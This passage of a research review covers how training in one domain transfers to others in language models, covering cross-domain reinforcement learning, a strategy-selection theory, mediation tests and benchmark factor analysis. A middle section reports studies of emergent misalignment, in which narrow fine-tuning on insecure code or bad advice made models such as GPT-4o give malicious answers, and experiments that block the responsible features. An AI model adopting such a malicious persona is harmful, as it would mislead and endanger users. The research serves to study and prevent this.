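With ACPBench, both fine-tuned models have a higher index than the reinforcement-learning model. Without it, only the reinforcement-learning model shows positive transfer. (The paper prints 68.6 for the thinking teacher, where its own scores give 86.)

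The value of 742 shows a second problem with ratios. The model improved very little at mathematics, and dividing by such a small gain produces a huge index. For the same reason, its non-reasoning index is six times as bad as the other fine-tuned model's, although it lost less on those tasks.

A relative gain also depends heavily on the starting score. A ten-point increase is a 100% gain from a score of 10 but only a 17% gain from a score of 60. One benchmark with a very low starting score can therefore determine the average, as ACPBench does here. The non-reasoning index has the same weakness. The base model scored only 10 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, and without CoQA the index falls from 29 to about 5. Listing the change in percentage points for each benchmark would avoid both problems.

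### Transfer among several domains

Training on other domains shows whether mathematics is typical. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 examples from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each domain separately and on all six together.

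Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped more on easier benchmarks than on harder ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which included far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles or tables. On this account, training in almost any domain helps the model use what it already knows, but it needs direct practice to learn skills it lacks. They didn't vary the pre-training data, so this remains a hypothesis. They also tried to rule out simpler effects of learning to follow instructions. They trained until scores stopped rising and checked that the 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better from the start, showed the same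 pattern.

Training on a mix of domains worked about as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixed run included the same 3,000 examples from the target domain plus 15,000 from the others, so the extra data did little harm.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7. But it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, from 82.3 to 73.1.

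In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of domains, including law, finance and medicine. They compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks, and measured changes in accuracy instead of ratios. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. One coding model gained 30 points in coding but lost 23 in other domains.

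Because these models differed in many ways, Hu, Zhu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but not on knowledge-heavy questions in law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy questions did transfer to mathematics and code. The researchers attribute this pattern to the structure of the reasoning, since mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. But this doesn't obviously explain why transfer works from law to mathematics and not the other way.

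### When mathematics harms code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that transfer between mathematics and code can hurt performance as well as help it. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. Their mathematics datasets included DeepScaleR, which contains varied problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. The benchmarks in the next table are two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP), one of mathematics problems (MATH500) and one of logic puzzles (Zebra).

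| Starting version | Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | MATH500 | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 56.4 | 0.3 |
| Base | DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 76.0 | 21.5 |
| Base | Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Base | Code | 80.5 | 67.4 | 50.8 | 31.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 82.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 31.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | DeepScaleR | 78.1 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
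| Instruction-tuned | Countdown | 79.9 | 61.2 | 72.4 | 29.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | Code | 84.2 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 32.1 |

Countdown training lowered the base model's average programming score from 67.5 to 29.6, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's score by only about two points. It seems unlikely that training a model to combine numbers destroyed that much knowledge of programming. DeepScaleR training raised the base model's score on one set of programming problems by 12 points and lowered it on the other by 26, which a general gain or loss of programming skill would not explain.

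The format of the answers is a more likely cause. Li, Pan and colleagues found that after training on code, the base model often wrote answers to other questions in a format the scoring program could not extract results from. This may be why its mathematics score fell while the instruction-tuned version's score rose. They also report that performance drops severely when the prompt template differs between training and testing.

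Format can create apparent gains too. The base model scored 0.3% on the logic puzzles, and training on code raised this to 31.2%, almost exactly the score of the instruction-tuned version before any reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation is that training taught the base model to present its answers in the expected format. Some of the gain may still come from real reasoning, but the scores alone can't show how much.

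This also helps reconcile the studies. Hu, Zhu and colleagues started their three single-domain runs from a model that had already learned to write out reasoning, and found that training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other. In the other study, the worst harm occurred in the base model, which had not learned to do so.

Some of the evidence for transfer between puzzles and mathematics is stronger. Training the base model on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie raised its MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4. But the instruction-tuned version scored 69.0 before this training, so here too, part of the base model's gain may come from learning what instruction tuning would have taught it.

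### Games as a source domain

Games seem to have less in common with written reasoning problems than mathematics does. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) turned several hundred games into grids of text characters in which a language model moves by naming actions. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these games, another on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

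| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games raised scores by 7.4 points and training on mathematics raised them by 6.3, so most of the gain from games was not specific to games. The remaining lead of 1.2 points is statistically significant for these models, but the researchers trained only one model in each condition, and a different random seed might reverse the order. The order also depended on the token limit per answer: mathematics training came first with limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and games training came first with the 32,000-token limit used in the table.

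One possible reason for the gains is that the models learned to finish their answers within the 32,000-token limit. Before training, 22.6% of answers reached the limit. After training on games, 6.5% did, and the average answer was about a third shorter. This 16-point drop is more than twice the gain in accuracy, so finishing more answers could account for much of the improvement. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers. That is consistent with a common cause for all three gains, but it does not explain why the gains differ.

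The benefit did not extend to harder tests. After training on games, accuracy on recent mathematics competitions fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, it fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The same data with opposite effects

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported that the effect of a source domain also depends on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT by reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had collected. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Some of these changes were tiny, but on six benchmarks both models' scores changed by more than two points.

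| Benchmark | Change in Qwen | Change in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (code) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse (calling external tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Science | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |

The Gemma and Qwen models differ in prior training as well as family, since only the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned. Gemma also gained only about 2 points on MATH500, compared with 12 for Qwen.

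Two laboratories got different results even with the same base model and nearly the same training. Huan and colleagues found small gains for Qwen on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and HaluEval, a test of detecting invented information in answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses of almost seven points on each. The gains in mathematics also differed, with AIME 2024 scores rising from 13.0 to 55.7 in the first study and from 14.3 to 33.1 in the second. So a change of a few points on one benchmark is weak evidence of transfer.

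Supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics did more harm, lowering the Qwen model's score on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on all 14. But part of what these papers call forgetting is probably a change in how the models answer. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0.0 on HaluEval, which requires a "Yes" or "No". Guessing would score higher, so the models must have failed to give answers that the scoring program accepted.

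A change in behaviour can also hide a skill the model still has. In one ToolUse question, Qwen made the correct tool call both before and after reinforcement learning. After training, however, it also wrote a made-up reply from the tool and repeated the call, so the scoring program marked the answer wrong.

### Choosing a strategy and executing it

To explain why the effects vary so much, Cheng, Huang and colleagues divide the solution of a problem $x$ into two steps. The model first chooses a strategy $z$, such as searching through all cases or simplifying an equation, and then uses it to produce an answer $y$:

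$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that solve the training problems more likely. How much this changes the choice on a new problem $x'$ depends on the overlap $c(x', x_i)$ between the features by which the model represents $x'$ and those of each training problem $x_i$. Each strategy gets a total

$$s(z) = \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ solves } x_i]$$

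where the last factor is 1 if the strategy works on $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be the set of strategies with the highest total, $M$ the set that would solve the new problem, and $\pi_0$ the model's probabilities before training. In the limit of long training, with almost no penalty for departing from the original model, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

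So training removes every strategy outside $S$ and leaves the proportions within $S$ unchanged.

Suppose a model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It trains on two problems that both overlap fully with the new problem. A and B solve both training problems and C solves only one, so their totals are 2, 2 and 1. Training therefore favours A and B, whose probabilities become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and C's probability becomes 0.

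The table below shows how the model's chance of solving a new problem changes, assuming it can carry out any strategy correctly. The last column shows supervised fine-tuning with a teacher that always uses B, because the theory predicts that fine-tuning keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrates most.

| Strategies that solve the new problem | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on B |
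|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The same training produces positive transfer in the first row and complete forgetting in the third. Fine-tuning causes larger gains or larger losses, depending on whether the teacher's strategy suits the new problem. In practice, training stops before the limit, so C would become rare instead of disappearing.

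Under the theory, the same training data can also help one model and hurt another. Suppose models choose among four strategies, A to D, and training leaves only A and B, in their original ratio. A new problem can be solved by A or C. One model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for A to D, and another with 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so both solve the problem half the time. After training, the first succeeds two thirds of the time and the second one third. Nobody has measured the strategies Qwen and Gemma use on the tasks where their results diverged, so it is unknown whether this happened to them.

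#### Do models only reuse old strategies?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined the methods Qwen used on 240 questions in mathematics, science and code. They sampled 16 answers to each question before and after training, and had another language model describe and group the methods. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. On one programming question, the base model used three methods and the trained model used only one of them.

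However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods were not necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples.

More attempts per problem give a better idea of what the base model could already do. With a single attempt, training raised Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the base model solved 27 and the trained model 25. This is consistent with training mainly making existing solutions more common, but the difference comes from two problems, one of which the base model solved only three times and the other only once.

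The results for BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes, fit the theory less well. Training on mathematics increased the number of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 out of 100. On one problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. If the base model already had a plan that worked, it almost certainly used it less than 0.3% of the time. Training on other problems could have amplified this rare plan or produced a new one. The theory cannot be used to tell which happened, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start.

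The theory establishes that transfer can occur without training creating a new shared representation. A model can improve at code after training on mathematics because it now uses a strategy that it already had and that works for both. However, the theory requires the features of mathematics and code problems to overlap. If they did not, $c$ would be zero and training on one would not change which strategy the model uses on the other. The overlap would have to come from pre-training, and the theory treats it as fixed during post-training.

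## Experiments on whether transfer depends on a shared mechanism

If reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model's code because the model represents the two kinds of problem alike, then removing what the representations have in common should remove the improvement. A test of this idea has four steps:

1. Find a representation that the model uses in both domains.
2. Train a copy of the model in the first domain and measure the change in the second, $\Delta$.
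3. Train another copy on the same data while blocking changes to that representation, and measure the change again, $\Delta_{\text{block}}$.
4. Repeat the third step, blocking random parts of the network instead.

The share of the transfer that depends on the representation is then

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{block}}}{\Delta}$$

Researchers can measure how much transfer depends on a shared mechanism by freezing that mechanism during training, which is a form of mediation analysis. Suppose training Llama-3.1-8B on sums raised its accuracy on questions about months by 10 percentage points, but by only 2 points when researchers froze the 28 neurons it uses for addition. Changes to those neurons would account for 80% of the transfer, provided that the model with frozen neurons still learned the sums and freezing 28 random neurons left the gain near 10 points.

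This test is needed even when separate experiments have shown both sharing and transfer. The model may use the same neurons for sums and months, but a gain on months could still come from something else, such as learning the answer format. Switching the neurons off after training would not show whether the gain came through them, because this lowers accuracy on months even in a model with no extra training.

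### Narrow training with broad effects

The closest thing to a full mediation test in language models comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security vulnerabilities, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

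In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models misaligned. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training drew on a representation the model already had.

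"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" uses a sparse autoencoder to look for a shared mechanism in GPT-4o. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The most influential one responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

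They propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pre-training text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those outputs more likely, which lowers the training loss. The character also affects answers on every other subject. The steering results fit this account but do not fully test it, because subtracting a toxic persona might improve a model's behavior whatever had made it malicious.

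### Blocking the features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervened during training instead. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers to prompts unrelated to finance from 0% to 40%. They then selected 20 features at layer 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one.

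Next, they trained new copies with a penalty on changes to those features. Let $z_k$ be the activation of feature $k$ in the model during training and $z_k^0$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_k \max(z_k - z_k^0,\, 0)^2$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. For features that fall with misalignment, the two activations swap places. If a feature of the first kind rose from 0.5 to 2, it would add $2.25\lambda$ to the loss, but if it fell to 0.3 it would add nothing.

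A weak penalty ($\lambda = 1{,}000$) reduced misalignment from 40% to 21%. A strong one ($\lambda = 100{,}000$) reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 largely avoided this side effect, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

The features found with financial advice also worked in six other domains, including health advice and code with vulnerabilities. Blocking them reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow tasks fell by 4%. Blocking random features, or the features that had changed most, achieved part of this reduction at best.

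The models still learned to give bad advice with the features blocked, so learning the narrow task evidently does not require the broad change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides further evidence from training on insecure code, where broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task.

However, the 93% figure applies to one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. As the misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with the original model's, and the misalignment disappeared. The effect therefore still passed through that layer, probably through features other than the original 20. They searched again and found some that could steer the model.

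### Do all the domains share one direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that models misaligned by different datasets converge on one misalignment direction. Their evidence, as described in a 2026 paper, was that the directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). That paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found low and sometimes negative similarities between the directions of models trained on advice and those of models trained on code. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model increased it.

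Yet Ustaomeroglu and Qu's financial features did reduce misalignment after training on vulnerable code. Their experiment used a different model, and a set of 20 features can cover several directions. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code and bad advice activated different mixtures of persona features. So the domains probably share some features rather than one common direction.

Other evidence for a common mechanism is less direct. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three attention heads whose activations in one model could partly replace those in another model that was fine-tuned differently. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This overlap is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the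 shift on one set of prompts caused the change on the other.

The behaviour is also less reliable than early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the behaviour was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The blocking experiments are therefore evidence about models and datasets in which the behaviour reliably occurs.

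Emergent misalignment reflects a change in disposition more than in skill. GPT-4o could presumably already write insecure code and imitate a villain, and fine-tuning made it more inclined to do so. The change was also easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on correct health advice for 35 steps, with four examples per step, only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned. A skill such as addition is unlikely to be learned or lost that quickly, so these results are weak evidence about how skills transfer.

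### A comparable test on a skill

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training were fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The paper conjectures that the representations behind such generalisation suddenly break and recover during pre-training, but it does not test this by intervention.

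In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested a similar idea on a skill. They trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the networks had to learn the map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the networks on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from both groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct.

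The 278 networks differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Their pre-training losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%.

In a separate version of the experiment, the researchers added each city's true coordinates to the residual stream throughout pre-training and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. This gain depended on each city having its correct coordinates. When the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%, although the network still learned the task within each group.

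They also copied representations from a good network to a poor one by penalising the squared distance between their activations at layer 5 of 6. This raised the accuracy of two poor networks to 28% and 27%. Training the poor networks to imitate the good network's outputs on the pre-training data left accuracy at about 7%, and keeping them close to their own original activations also did not help. Copying even worked for a network whose pre-training data contained no relations between American cities and cities elsewhere, whereas fine-tuning such networks on the missing relations left accuracy at 11%.

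Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with a language model, Pythia-160M, which had to combine two facts it had learned separately about invented people and places. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 22% accuracy. Keeping the model close to its own activations at layer 10 of 12 gave 26%, and copying that layer from a stronger model gave 40%. Copying layer 2 did no better than keeping the model close to its own activations.

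This is good evidence that a suitable representation can cause a skill to carry over from one set of inputs to another. But the task is the same for both groups of cities, so the two groups are much more alike than sums and months are. The experiments also add a representation to networks that lack it, so they do not show whether a network that already generalises would stop without it. A copied layer contains everything the good network encodes there, not just the map. Yang and Park also found no property of the representations that reliably identified the good networks in advance.

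### Orbits without Newton's law

The orbit-predicting transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* is a case where transfer failed. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' next positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

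$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the network predicted orbits by computing this force, it should need few examples to learn to output the force. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The regression produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the regression recovered Newton's law every time. The five formulas show that the network's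 predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network used five laws, since symbolic regression can fit different formulas to different samples of the same inaccurate predictions.

#### The inductive-bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces for reasons specific to forces, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test of inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way instead of another when it has little data. The test is easiest to explain with Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board position.

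The researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and recorded its answers $\hat m(x)$ for other games $x$. They repeated this with 100 datasets and computed two scores:

$$R = P(\hat m(x_i) = \hat m(x_j) \mid \text{same board})$$

$$D = P(\hat m(x_i) \ne \hat m(x_j) \mid \text{different boards})$$

They rescaled both scores, $R$ and $D$, so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that answered 1 for every input would have a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of zero. For orbits, they replaced the random labels with functions of the quantities in Newton's mechanics. The network often gave similar answers for very different states.

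The Othello results make the link between a world model and transfer less straightforward. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict moves with one that started from random weights. The last three rows give accuracy on new tasks that depend only on the board.

| | Random weights | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| $D$ | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |
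| Which half of the board has more black pieces | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more pieces on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pre-training improved accuracy on all three tasks even though it did not improve either score. Vafa and colleagues found that the pre-trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves. The networks had probably learned enough about the board to determine the legal moves, and this partial knowledge could still have helped with the new tasks.

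The paper also claims that networks with better probe scores transfer better, but it gives the correlations without their signs. Recomputing them from the published tables gives nearly the same sizes (0.46 to 0.97 for the losses). However, the direction counts against the claim, since networks with a higher combined score, $R/(1-D)$, had higher losses on the new tasks.

#### A reply with shorter contexts

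*From Kepler to Newton* attributes part of the network's failure on orbits to how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's embeddings with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a network cannot compute distances well without accurate positions.

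The new study used continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions during training. When the network was given only two past positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$), compared with about 0.9 when it was given 100. This makes the original failure look less like a general limit of transformers. But the probe shows only that the force is decodable, and the study did not repeat the fine-tuning test. The strength of the sun's gravity was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on position. The results are therefore not evidence that the network learned the role of mass.

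Fine-tuning the short-context and long-context networks on the same few forces would come close to a mediation test. If the short-context network's force representation helps transfer, that network should learn from fewer examples, and deleting the representation should remove this advantage.

### Using transplants to improve generalisation

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, tried to improve transfer by separating what stays the same across domains from what changes. They assume that a hidden factor $u$ influences both the input $x$ and the label $y$. In domain $s$, the best prediction is then

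$$P^s(y \mid x) = \sum_u P^s(u \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, u)$$

The first factor, called abduction, infers the hidden factor from the input and can differ between domains. The second, called deduction, predicts the label from the input and the hidden factor, and stays the same across domains. The training data determine only the sum, so many pairs of factors fit the data equally well.

A representation transplant changes an activation vector $w$ from domain $s$ into one suited to domain $s'$:

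$$T(w) = w + L\,(A_s^\top - A_{s'}^\top)\,w$$

Here $A_s$ and $A_{s'}$ extract the information for abduction in the two domains, and $D$ extracts the information for deduction. The method chooses $L$ so that $A_s^\top L = A_{s'}^\top L = I$ and $D^\top L = 0$. The transplant therefore leaves the deduction readout unchanged and makes the abduction readout in the new domain equal to the old readout in the original domain.

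For example, let $w = (2, 1)$ and $L = (1, 0)$, and let $D$ read the second coordinate. Suppose $A_s$ reads the first coordinate, while $A_{s'}$ reads the first plus four times the second. The abduction reading of $w$ is 2 in the old domain and 6 in the new one, so the transplant subtracts 4 from the first coordinate and gives $(-2, 1)$. The deduction reading is still 1, and the abduction reading in the new domain is now $-2 + 4 = 2$, which matches the original reading in the old domain.

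Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used transplants to generate possible new domains that fit the training data, and trained a classifier to do well on the worst of them. In one test, the classifier had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. A digit's colour usually matched its label in the two training domains, but usually didn't in the new one. The method reached 76% accuracy in the new domain, while 14 other methods scored about 10% because they relied on colour.

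The researchers also varied how many of the 128 dimensions the transplant could use. The error rate in the new domain stayed near 23% up to 113 dimensions and rose to about 90% at 128, which left little or no room for the deduction part. This resembles a blocking experiment, since shrinking the supposedly common component removed the transfer. But the researchers inferred from accuracy that this component contained the digit's shape, rather than checking directly.

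The benefits were much smaller on photographs and drawings of objects. The method averaged 84.6% on the PACS benchmark, slightly below the 85.5% of ordinary training. On OfficeHome it averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training and 68.7% for the best alternative. The method's guarantee assumes that every transplanted activation corresponds to a possible input in the new domain, which nobody can check without data from that domain.

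### Which links rest on interventions

The link from narrow training to broad misbehaviour has the best experimental support, because blocking a small set of features removed most of the effect while the model still learned the narrow task. For skills, the city experiments show that supplying a good representation can make a model generalise. The coloured-digit experiments suggest the same, but it is less certain what the common component contains.

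Researchers have inferred, but not shown, that the gains from mathematics training and the data saved by pre-training on text or brackets depend on a shared mechanism. The theorems on robust agents do not settle this, because they constrain how an agent behaves but not how training improved its behaviour. The interventions on addition and months establish that the two share a mechanism, but researchers have not yet measured whether training on one improves the other.

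## Benchmark statistics: why models good at one task tend to be good at others

Public leaderboards list benchmark scores for thousands of models, while training experiments compare only a handful. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured this by calculating rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test typically predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test would.

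A mechanism shared by all these tasks would produce such correlations. But the correlations would also arise if larger models were better at every task for separate reasons.

### Finding one dimension in many scores

Two statistical methods summarise such correlations. Take these invented scores of four models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 |
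| B | 55 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 35 | 55 | 35 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 55 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of the scores $x$ that varies most between models:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)$$

Here the best weights are equal, so the first component amounts to the average score, and it captures 76% of the total variance. It separates A from the rest but gives B, C and D the same value, although each is good at a different subject. Those differences make up the other 24%.

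Factor analysis tries to explain only the correlations. It assumes that

$$x = \Lambda f + e$$

where $f$ contains a few hidden factors for each model, $\Lambda$ contains the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor), and $e$ is the part of each score peculiar to one benchmark, including measurement error. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Every pair in the table has a correlation of 0.64, so each loading is 0.8 and the factor explains 64% of each benchmark's variance. It also explains 100% of the *common* variance, because there is no second factor to share it with. One small table thus yields 76%, 64% or 100%, depending on the method and the denominator.

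Two analyses from 2026 report that a single dimension, which researchers call a general capability factor, accounts for most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 12 benchmarks across 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and found that the first principal component captured 79.4% of the total variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the total variance. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

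Both studies used parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. This method compares the variance each dimension carries with the variance of dimensions in random data of the same shape. In Zhu's data, the first component carried as much variance as 9.53 average benchmarks, while random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second carried 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce, so Zhu kept only the first.

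*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. It labelled these factors as skills, such as understanding long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Some groupings are unexpected. For example, a mathematics benchmark and a test of faithful summaries load on the same factor, perhaps because both require exact answers.

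A general factor and a set of separate skills can describe the same data equally well. Suppose two algebra tests load 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on a second factor, while two coding tests load 0.8 and −0.4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives an algebra factor, on which the algebra tests load 0.85 and the coding tests 0.28, and a coding factor, on which the coding tests load 0.85 and the algebra tests 0.28. Both descriptions imply correlations of 0.80 within a subject and 0.48 between subjects, so choosing between them requires a convention or evidence beyond these correlations.

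### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but few models take every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. They put all the models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

$$\mathrm{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

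where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts about 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

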